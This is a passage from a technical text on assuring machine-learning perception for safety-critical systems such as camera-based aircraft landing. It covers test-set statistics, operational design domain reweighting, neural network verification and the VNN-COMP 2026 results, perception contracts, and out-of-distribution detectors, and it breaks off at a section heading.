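The rule of three applies to the population from which the tests were drawn. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who collects 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who collects 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier's accuracy on random photographs of German cats and dogs would be 90.7%. Both testers did their work correctly, and collecting more photographs in the same proportions would not have corrected either figure.

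A dataset designed for coverage contains rare combinations about as often as common ones, which helps find failures but distorts the average accuracy. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) tested an object detector on sets of photographs that covered all combinations of two, three or four labels, such as "person" and "vehicle". The stricter the coverage requirement, the less the test data resembled the detector's training data. They conclude that such tests can never reproduce the developer's accuracy figure. This is a strong claim to base on an experiment with one detector and a rudimentary set of labels, but the mismatch would affect the test results of any model whose accuracy varies between combinations.

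Even with a representative sample, a low average error rate can hide a group of inputs on which the model nearly always fails. Researchers call this hidden stratification when nobody has labelled the group. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images*, imagine a model with an error rate of 1% for an application that tolerates 5%. If a minority makes up 1% of the population, the model could be wrong about every member of it and right about everyone else.

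The rule of three doesn't exclude consistent failure on a rare group of inputs. After 3,000 tests without an error, the bound on the error rate is 1 in 1,000, and a model can satisfy it while always failing on a kind of approach that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the total. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 within a group, testers need about 3,000 error-free tests from that group. If the group makes up 1% of a random sample, they have to collect about 300,000 inputs or look for members of the group deliberately.

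Wiesbrock describes a train system that is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most 10⁻⁸ of cases. Its failure rate is 10⁻¹⁰ for people with light skin and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for people with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is approximately 10⁻⁸ and the system passes. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately, which works only for groups that someone has identified.

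Failures can also cluster in places that no ordinary label describes. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports on small networks trained on an artificial prediction task with sharp cutoffs between categories. Three of them had an average error less than a thirtieth of the permitted maximum, but their worst errors were twelve times the limit for single cases. Three related networks got the category wrong in 473 cases, 433 of which lay in a narrow band around the cutoffs. A coverage bin much wider than that band would mix these cases with many easy ones.

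### Whether there can ever be enough images

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that in most domains nobody can collect a test set good enough to certify a vision model for safety-critical use. The required failure rates are very low, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a key aircraft component. They also observe that most image datasets are quota samples, in which the collectors choose categories, sometimes set a number of images for each, and fill them with whatever images they can find. Such a sample gives reliable estimates only if, among other things, the collectors choose images nearly at random within each category.

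Their main step is a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared difference between the accuracy measured on n images and the accuracy on all N possible images:

MSE = E[ρ²] × ((N − 1)/n) × (1 − n/N) × σ².

Here ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the sample and whether the model is right about it, and σ² is the variance of the model's correctness, which is at most 1/4. In a random sample, the average of ρ² is 1/(N − 1), so the error shrinks as n grows. In any other sample, the collected images are not enough to work out ρ. The worst possible value of ρ makes the expected squared error about σ² for any n up to half the population, which is too large to be a useful limit.

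To show the scale of the problem, they set ρ to 0.1, which social scientists regard as small. A sample of half of all possible images would then be no more accurate than a random sample of 100. They infer that estimating the true accuracy to within 5 percentage points would require at least half the population, or 5 × 10¹⁹ of the 10²⁰ images.

That inference doesn't hold. By their own bound, ρ² can't exceed n/(N − n) in a sample smaller than half the population, so a correlation of 0.1 is impossible in a sample of less than about 1% of it. Real test sets are far smaller than that. If a million images out of 10²⁰ overstate the accuracy by one percentage point, ρ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The formula supports only the narrower conclusion that the measured accuracy may be close to the true one, but nobody can tell from the test images alone. Goldman and Tsotsos also give empirical reasons for doubt,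 citing classifiers that did much worse on new test sets collected in the same way as the originals.

Random sampling is possible in some settings. A hospital could test a model on every X-ray it takes in a year and apply the result to the next year, if it assumes that the X-rays will be similar. An airline could do the same with recorded landing approaches, though the result would apply only to its own routes and cameras.

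A simulator can generate as many images as engineers need, with the correct answer for each. Engineers could draw 3 million random approaches and, if the network made no errors, claim an error rate below 1 in a million for approaches in that simulator. They would still have to show that the result holds for real images. Bougacha and colleagues' network did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other source, so testing it only in X-Plane would have given a misleadingly low bound on its error rate.

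**Adaptive search.** Finding failures doesn't require a representative sample, because a wrong output is a failure however it was found. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) and its successor, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), describe Sim-ATAV, a tool that uses a covering array for parameters with a few separate values, then searches the continuous parameters for values that make the vehicle violate a requirement (falsification). For the landing system, the array could select the runway and time of day, while the search varied distance and angles to find where the calculated corners are furthest off.

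This search is a good answer to the complaint that developers can't find failures with a biased dataset, but it doesn't give them an error rate. It is designed to concentrate on difficult cases, so the share of tests that fail isn't directly related to the share of flights that will fail. To get a rate, engineers have to add how often each condition occurs, as the runway study in the first section did with its assumptions about glide slopes. If the search finds no failures, it may still have missed one that depends on more parameters than the array combines.

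**Probabilistic ODD models.** Wiesbrock tries to supply those frequencies. His model, a probabilistically extended ontology, starts with a structured list of everything that can occur in the ODD and divides the domain into cells, each a combination of properties. It then gives every cell a probability. Experts don't have to estimate millions of these one by one. They specify how common each property is on its own and how some properties depend on others, such as temperature on the season, and an algorithm calculates the rest. Testers can draw new test cases from the model or reweight old results with

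error rate = Σ φᵢμᵢ,

where φᵢ is the probability of cell i and μᵢ is the model's error rate in it. With Germany's proportions of cats and dogs as weights, both testers would have arrived at 90.7%.

Wiesbrock and Großmann tested the idea on a pedestrian classifier whose developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. A test set that gave every combination equal weight produced a clearly different accuracy. Matching the frequency of each label brought the result much closer to the developer's figure, and modelling the dependencies between labels brought it closer still. They drew all the test sets from the classifier's own training data, so the experiment shows that the weights can recover the developer's figure, but not whether the classifier would be as accurate on a real street.

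The method also needs the error rate to be the same throughout each cell, which Wiesbrock calls the uniformity hypothesis. Goldman and Tsotsos consider this a weakness of weighting, because it can't remove a bias in how images were chosen within a cell. Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly ever refine the cells far enough to make the error rate uniform, but argues that any approximation of the population is better than none. His own example shows that a poor approximation can be worse than none. If the first tester, who measured 94%, had wrongly believed that 90% of the animals were dogs, reweighting would have changed the result to 86%, which is further from the true figure.

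The method also still requires many tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that, for a single cell with a claimed failure rate of 5%, checking the claim to within half a percentage point takes 9,326 tests, even if the testers accept a 20% risk of each kind of wrong verdict. They propose generating most of the tests in simulation, which again raises the question of whether simulated images resemble real ones. For a landing system, the model's main advantage is that its assumptions are written down, so an airline can check the stated frequency of each approach angle against its flight records and correct any that are wrong.

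### Parameters nobody listed

A coverage report can prove that the data have a gap. If no image combines a distance of 3 nautical miles with a lateral angle of 4°, the reviewer knows that nobody has tested the model there. A report that shows no gaps proves much less, because it covers only the listed parameters.

For example, the landing domain requires clear daylight but has no parameter for the direction of the sun. All 1,500 pairs could come from images with the sun behind the camera, and the coverage would still be 100%. Goldman and Tsotsos recall the same problem in survey statistics, where Neyman showed that a non-random sample of Italian towns gave unsatisfactory results for the variables its designers had not controlled.

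A reviewer can learn more by asking how the developers selected the images. In a random sample of real approaches, unlisted conditions appear about as often as they do in operation. If pilots face the sun on 1% of approaches, a sample of 3,000 will include about 30 such cases, but a condition that occurs on 1 approach in 10,000 has a 74% chance of being absent. If the developers instead filled the bins with rendered images, the software's settings determined the sun's position, so the reviewer has to ask for those settings.

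## Proving that a model behaves correctly inside the domain

A proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that nobody would think to test. This is possible because a trained neural network is a fixed formula that multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and applies a few simple functions. A program can analyze that formula much as a person would analyze an equation.

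The claim always has the same form:

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P,

where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and P is a property of the output. Together, X and P make up a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough for a program or a proof to check. A program that takes a network and a specification and looks for a proof is called a verifier. It may find a proof, or it may find a counterexample, which is an input in X for which P is false. Often it finds neither before its time runs out.

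### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest method carries ranges of values through the network. Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A very small network with two inputs might be

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5), y = h2 − h1.

Suppose we want to prove that y > 0 whenever both inputs are between 0.4 and 0.6. The difference x1 − x2 is between −0.2 and 0.2, so h1 is between 0 and 0.2. The expression x1 + x2 − 0.5 is between 0.3 and 0.7, and ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so h2 is also between 0.3 and 0.7. The smallest h2 minus the largest h1 is 0.3 − 0.2, so y is at least 0.1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in this domain.

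If the inputs can range from 0.3 to 0.7, the same steps give h1 ≤ 0.4 and h2 ≥ 0.1, so the lower bound on y is −0.3 and the proof fails. Yet y never falls below 0.1. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as if they varied independently, and no single input produces both the largest h1 and the smallest h2. The largest h1 occurs at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.3, where h2 is 0.5. The smallest h2 occurs when both inputs are 0.3, where h1 is 0. A failed proof therefore does not mean the network fails. Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false, but incomplete, meaning that it cannot prove some true properties.

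Tracking how the values depend on the inputs gives better bounds. When x1 − x2 is between −0.4 and 0.4, h1 never exceeds 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.2. Substituting this into the formula for y gives y ≥ 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.7, which is at least −0.1. This bound is closer to the true minimum but is still not a proof.

### Splitting the problem

A verifier can finish the proof by dividing the problem into smaller ones. For example, it can cut the range of x1 into five slices, each 0.08 wide, and compute interval bounds for each slice. It can also consider the two states of a ReLU separately. If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and y = 2x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If x1 < x2, then h1 = 0 and y = x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is also at least 0.1. The other ReLU needs no split, because its input is always positive.

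| Method, with inputs from 0.3 to 0.7 | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.3 |
| Linear bounds | −0.1 |
| Intervals on five slices of x1 | 0.02 |
| One case for each state of h1 | 0.1 |

In branch and bound, the verifier splits the domain into parts and computes bounds on the network's output for each part. It sets aside the parts where the bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. In constraint solving, the verifier instead writes the network as a set of equations, adds the condition that the property is false, and looks for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

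Both methods can be complete, meaning that they would settle every question given unlimited time. But n ReLUs that could each be active or inactive produce up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in the worst case.

### Collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network took five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and output advice either to turn or to stay on course because the aircraft was "clear of conflict".

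Checking every combination of states for 300 ReLUs would mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. It lets some ReLU equations be temporarily false while it searches for a solution, then repairs them. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when it has to, and many never needed a split. Earlier tools built for this purpose had only handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 ReLUs or similar units.

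The researchers proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does if the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs don't change the advice.

Some of the original ACAS Xu problems took days, and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that they have since become routine. In that competition, verifiers had just under two minutes for each of 186 combinations of a property and a network. Three verifiers settled all 186. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found a counterexample, a specific situation in which the network violates the property, in the other 47.

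The proofs apply to the network's advice for a given set of five numbers. They don't show that the sensors report those numbers correctly, or that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision.

### How far verification has scaled

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. In the competition's regular track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. These are some of its results:

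| Benchmark | Network | Property | Proofs | Counter-examples | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | Rules for collision advice | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | Same class after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Same class after a tiny change to every pixel | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| YOLO | Much reduced version of an object detector | Still finds the object after a bounded change to the image | 66 | 0 | 72 |
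| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same sign after small changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 45 |

VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. In the 2025 competition, the VGG-16, transformer and YOLO benchmarks were in the extended track, which was for problems that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include in the regular track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). All three were in the regular track in 2026.

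However, parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers are tiny by current standards, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 problems unsettled within the limit of 100 seconds each. The number of undecided ReLUs, which could be in either state, matters more. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

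The results also show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits a problem. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, while the winner proved 1,982.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but they may lose accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved the answer robust for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Developers of a landing system would have to decide whether a stronger guarantee is worth more wrong answers on ordinary images.

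### The proved network and the running one

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over the real numbers, but a computer runs it with floating-point numbers. These have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds the result of nearly every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network.

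Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, show that this gap can make a proof wrong in practice. They took a trained network that a complete verifier had declared robust and searched for inputs on which it was not robust when run. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier returned wrong results. They conclude that a verifier must model the rounding exactly or allow for it conservatively. The margin of 0.1 in the hand-worked example is far larger than any rounding error, but a margin of a billionth might not be.

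The competition's organisers faced the same problem. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within X, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of the software. If that output violates the property only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the verifier still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a boundary may still depend on numerical details.

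Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. The 2026 report lists 94 incorrect results for the verifier in fourth place and one for the winner, including violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample. Wrong proofs are harder to catch. The tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

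Another entry, SobolBox, only samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. When it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, a result its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". It still earned full marks on two benchmarks. The organisers want verifiers to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check, and an aviation authority would have good reason to ask for the same.

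### No formula for a runway

Engineers could state the collision rules because the network's inputs are the quantities the rules refer to. For example, "the intruder is far away" becomes a range of values for the distance input. A landing camera supplies only pixels, and nobody can define a runway in terms of pixel values. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of vision-based landing, notes that machine-learning components that estimate an aircraft's position generally have no specification.

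Researchers therefore tend to prove something narrower, called local robustness. They start with an image whose correct answer they know and prove that the model gives that answer for every image within a small distance of it. In the transformer benchmark, each colour value may change by up to 1/255 of its range, a single level of brightness. The images have 3,072 colour values, so the region can contain 3³⁰⁷² different images, a number with 1,466 digits, and they all look the same to a person. A foggy version of the original would differ by far more than one level, so it would lie outside the region. Even if engineers proved local robustness around all 12,212 images in the LARD training set, the proofs would leave nearly all of the landing domain uncovered.

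Pixel changes are also an awkward way to describe a flight, because the camera moves. The MetaRoom benchmark instead uses camera movements in images of indoor scenes. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties and found counterexamples to 6, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. The landing domain covers more than 5 kilometres, which is an enormously larger range, although the comparison is rough because moving a metre changes the view of a distant runway less than that of a nearby chair.

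Another approach puts a second network, a generator, in front of the one being checked. One benchmark uses a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing variations in the surroundings, and produces an image the camera might see. The verifier then has four inputs to deal with instead of thousands, and engineers can write X as a range of positions. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 60 problems in the benchmark.

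These proofs apply only to images the generator can draw, so they don't cover a wet taxiway if it never learned to draw one. It can also be unclear which network caused a counterexample. In a similar benchmark, a generator draws a vehicle at a specified distance and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. In each of those 12 cases, the second network may have misjudged the distance, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place.

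### Contracts that limit perception error

Engineers can avoid specifying images if they specify how wrong the perception system may be. A perception contract gives the set of estimates that the perception system might return for each true state of the aircraft. *Refining Perception Contracts* describes replacing the camera and its networks with these sets, then proving that the rest of the system meets its safety requirement. If the real estimates always stay within the contract, the proof also holds for the real system.

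An invented example shows how this works. Let d be the aircraft's distance in metres to one side of the centreline, which must never exceed 20. At each step, the autopilot corrects half of the offset that the camera reports. If the report is wrong by e metres, the new offset is

d − 0.5(d + e) = 0.5d − 0.5e.

Suppose the contract limits the error to 2 metres plus a tenth of the true offset. At 20 metres the error is at most 4 metres, so the new offset is at most 10 + 2 = 12 metres. Smaller starting offsets give smaller new offsets, so an aircraft that starts within 20 metres of the centreline stays within that distance, and this can be proved without analysing pixels.

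The contract is hard to choose. One that allowed errors of 30 metres everywhere would probably cover nearly everything the camera does, but the proof would fail because the new offset could reach 25 metres. A very tight contract would make the proof easy, but the real camera would soon violate it.

The example also shows why the limit should depend on the aircraft's state. When the aircraft is on the centreline, an error of 30 metres moves it 15 metres to the side, which is still acceptable, but at the edge the same error can take it out of bounds. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) describes how to calculate the risk of each possible error in each state and use those risks to train the network to avoid the most dangerous errors. The calculation also identifies the states in which small errors matter most, so developers can collect more data there.

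In flight, the true state has to be inferred from the camera's estimate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) therefore reverses the contract. Given the estimate, its method returns a set that contains the true state with high probability. In experiments, a quadcopter landed safely on its pad when its controller used these sets, but not when the controller ignored them. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a controller that acts on the riskiest states in such a set.

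According to the same paper, researchers had already built contracts for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. They built the contracts from data, so someone still has to show that the perception system stays within them in use. If 3,000 independent approaches produce no violation, the rule of three limits the rate of violations to 1 in 1,000 approaches, and the proof can't support a stronger claim. The proof does make testing more useful, because testers can count violations instead of working out how every small error would affect the flight. But a confident error, such as the misplaced far end in the first section, could violate the contract, and the proof would then no longer apply.

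### Who guarantees the world model?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems in general, with three parts: a world model, which mathematically describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that checks the system against both. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that their system is safe, as builders of critical infrastructure already must. The paper argues that research could plausibly produce systems that have such guarantees and still compete with those that don't.

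Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification derives guarantees from fully specified rules and symbols, which are rarely available for the real world. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and Dickson doubts that anyone could collect enough for strong guarantees.

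The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection about biology. The speaker estimates that one proposal would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers don't know what much of human RNA does. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't see this as a substitute for work on AI safety.

In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, an advocate describes a method that extracts a program from a trained network. The network had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what it had learned into Python code, and the researchers used Dafny, a language for writing programs with proofs, to show that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. He calls this a toy example. It also avoids the disputed step of modelling the world, because mathematics defines the correct sum.

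The same speaker wants the law to prohibit artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, and compares this with the rules for selling medicines. The comparison supports demanding something weaker than proof, because drug companies establish a medicine's risks through trials on people, without a complete model of the human body. Their figures apply to patients like those in the trials.

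Some advocates have replied that they accept most of Dickson's specific points but draw different conclusions. They agree that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles, but they expect AI to become much better at mathematics, and they think more powerful adversaries will make strong guarantees more necessary. The 2026 competition offers some support for their expectation about mathematics. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers built over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It settled 3,108 problems in the regular track, and the organisers marked none of its results as incorrect.

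Progress of this kind makes proofs easier to produce, but it doesn't answer Dickson's main objection, because a better verifier will prove a theorem about a wrong world model as readily as about a right one. Both sides can accept that a proof's guarantee depends on its assumptions, but they disagree about whether anyone can justify those assumptions for systems that act in the open world.

The answer probably depends on the system. Engineers have tested models of how an aircraft moves against many real flights, so they have good reason to rely on them in a proof. They have far less evidence for their models of what a camera will record, and no adequate model exists of how an arbitrary molecule affects the human body. Chip designers face a similar limit. They prove small parts of a design correct, such as the circuit for division, and test the larger design with random inputs.

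Engineers can also check some assumptions during operation. While satellite navigation works, an aircraft can compare each camera estimate with its known position and stop using the camera if the error exceeds what the contract allows. One reason to have the camera is that satellite navigation can fail. When it does, the aircraft's software has to estimate from the image itself whether the contract is likely to hold.

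## Building a detector for unfamiliar inputs

A detector's score measures how closely an image, or the network's response to it, resembles the training examples. This is only indirect evidence of whether the network has located the runway's corners correctly.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), treats detection as a statistical test with two error rates: how often it flags a familiar input, and how often it accepts an unfamiliar one. The report also notes that a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, too many for many outlier tests to work well. Most detectors therefore use a shorter summary, typically the image's features, the few hundred or few thousand numbers that one of the network's last layers computes. An image with abnormal features is itself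 abnormal, but an image with ordinary features may still be unusual in a way that the features don't record.

### Scores from the network's outputs

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest detector, Hendrycks and Gimpel's method, flags an input if the network's highest class probability for it falls below a threshold. The only data it needs are some familiar inputs for setting that threshold. It relies on the network spreading its probability over several classes when an input is unfamiliar.

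Softmax depends only on the differences between logits and discards their overall level. The energy score keeps it:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

For logits of 10, 0 and 0, the sum is e¹⁰ + 2, or about 22,028. For logits of 3, −7 and −7, it is about 20.1.

| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999 | −10.0 |
| 3, −7, −7 | 0.9999 | −3.0 |

In both rows one logit is 10 above the others, so the probabilities are identical. The energies differ by 7, and an energy-based detector rates the input with the higher energy, −3, as less familiar.

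The energy score needs no extra data either. It relies on familiar inputs producing larger logits, which often happens because the network has learned features that respond strongly to the classes it was trained on. But the usual training loss doesn't enforce this, because adding the same number to every logit of a training image leaves its probabilities, and therefore its loss, unchanged.

Another method, ODIN, tries to sharpen the softmax score. It divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class y. In the form that Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, give, the altered image is

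x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log p_y(x)).

ODIN relies on these changes raising the scores of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones. Developers usually need some examples of unfamiliar inputs to choose the temperature and the step size ε.

### Distances in feature space

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features h(x) are from the nearest class average:

M(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)′ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

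Here μ_c is the average of the features of the training images in class c, and the matrix S describes how features vary, separately and together, around those averages. Computing both requires a labelled training set. The score assumes that each class forms a single elliptical cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. For example, if two unrelated features have standard deviations of 4 and 1, a point 4 units from the centre scores 1 if it lies along the first feature's axis and 16 if it lies along the second's.

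The leverage that chemists use is essentially this distance, computed with one cloud for the whole training set. The corner-finding network has no classes, so its developers could also use a single cloud. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the overall cloud from the distance to the nearest class. Mahalanobis++ scales each image's feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance.

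Nearest-neighbour detectors don't assume any shape. Their score is

D_k(x) = ‖h(x) − h₍ₖ₎‖,

where h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest set of features from the training images. They need no labels, but they assume that the training images are dense enough for every familiar input to have close neighbours. They also have to store the features. For the 1.2 million training photographs of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, 2,048 features per photograph take up about 10 gigabytes.

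### Combined scores

A detector can also combine features with logits. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) starts from the observation that the features of training images vary mainly in a limited number of directions. It measures the part of h(x) that lies outside those directions, r(x), and turns its length into an extra logit, v = α‖r(x)‖. The constant α makes v as large, on average over the training images, as the largest ordinary logit. The score is the probability that softmax would give this invented class:

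ViM(x) = exp(v) / (exp(v) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)).

If v is 4 for both inputs in the table, the scores are 0.002 for (10, 0, 0) and 0.73 for (3, −7, −7). If v is 12, even (10, 0, 0) scores 0.88, so unusual features can outweigh large logits. ViM needs the training images but not their labels. It assumes that unfamiliar inputs either produce small logits or have features outside the usual directions.

Other detectors alter the features before computing the energy. SCALE rescales them, and ReAct caps unusually large ones, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs produce a few very strong responses. GRAM records how features vary together in early, middle and late layers, and checks whether those patterns in a new image fall within the range found in the training images.

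### Models of the images themselves

A density model estimates p(x), the probability of an image x under the training distribution, and flags improbable images. It can be trained on unlabelled images, but it assumes that unfamiliar images are improbable in the respects that matter. In a picture of a landing approach, most of the pixels show fields and sky, which can dominate the estimate. Diers and Pigorsch describe a remedy that splits the probability into p(x) = p(x_S) · p(x_B), where x_S is the content that determines the answer and x_B is the background. A second model estimates p(x_B), and subtracting log p(x_B) from log p(x) leaves log p(x_S). The split assumes that content and background are independent, which is doubtful for runways because they are usually surrounded by mown grass.

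An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image x with an encoder A and rebuilds it with a decoder B. Its score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − B(A(x))‖². It learns from unlabelled images, and the method relies on the assumption that it will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Cima and colleagues describe a taxiing system that can stop the aircraft if a probabilistic autoencoder flags the camera image. The system's designers did not consider the autoencoder a trusted component, so they did not use it to enforce safety. The system can also stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show the aircraft too far outside its safety margins, or if conventional image processing disagrees significantly with the network about where the centreline is.

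### Ensembles

Developers can train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and measure how much they disagree. For M classifiers with outputs p₁, …, p_M and average output p̄, a common measure is

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), with H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c.

The entropy H is high when probability is spread over many classes. If two networks both output (0.5, 0.5) for an ambiguous image, the measure is 0 because their predictions match. If one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the measure is 0.69. For networks that output corner positions, the variance between their answers measures their disagreement. An ensemble needs only the ordinary training data, but it takes M times as much computation. A substitute that takes less computation is to run one network several times with different units switched off at random. Both methods assume that predictions agree where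 there was enough training data and diverge elsewhere.

### Outlier exposure

All these detectors can work without examples of unfamiliar inputs, apart from those used for tuning. Outlier exposure uses such examples to train the classifier itself, by minimising

E[L(f(x), y)] + λ E[CE(f(x̃), U)],

where x is a familiar image with label y, L is the ordinary loss, and x̃ is an outlier. The cross-entropy CE is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, as in the uniform distribution U, and λ sets how much the outliers count. The method assumes that future unfamiliar inputs will have enough in common with the chosen outliers.

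Diers and Pigorsch cite evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of unfamiliar images. They also trained a separate classifier on a network's softmax outputs, using photographs of food as outliers, and report that it worked on other collections too. Such results mean little if the outliers and the test images share categories, because the detector is then an ordinary classifier for those categories. Zhang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) that an earlier version of their benchmark had this flaw.

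### Setting the threshold

Developers can set a threshold using familiar inputs alone. They score images held back from training and choose the value that 95% of the scores fall below. The false-alarm rate will then be about 5% if familiar images in operation resemble the held-back ones, but the share of unfamiliar images the detector will catch in use remains unknown.

An aircraft flying at 140 knots crosses the landing domain's distance range in about 75 seconds. A camera taking ten images per second would produce 750 images in that time, so a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 37 false alarms on an ordinary approach. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove isolated ones, but not a run of alarms with a common cause, such as a pattern of unusual, harmless shadows.

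The rarity of unfamiliar inputs makes each alarm less informative. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD and the detector catches 95% of these. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)a),

where π is the share of inputs that are OOD, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate.

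| False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real, with 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 49% |

The lower rows are optimistic because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms usually lowers the detection rate too. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also hard to set accurately. If the developers held back 7,868 images, the number of LARD training images inside the landing cone, only about eight would be above the threshold, and those eight might all come from the same approach. Mostly false alarms are more acceptable if each alarm only makes the system ignore a single camera image than if it makes the aircraft break off a landing, which is much more disruptive.

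### Near, far and mislabelled

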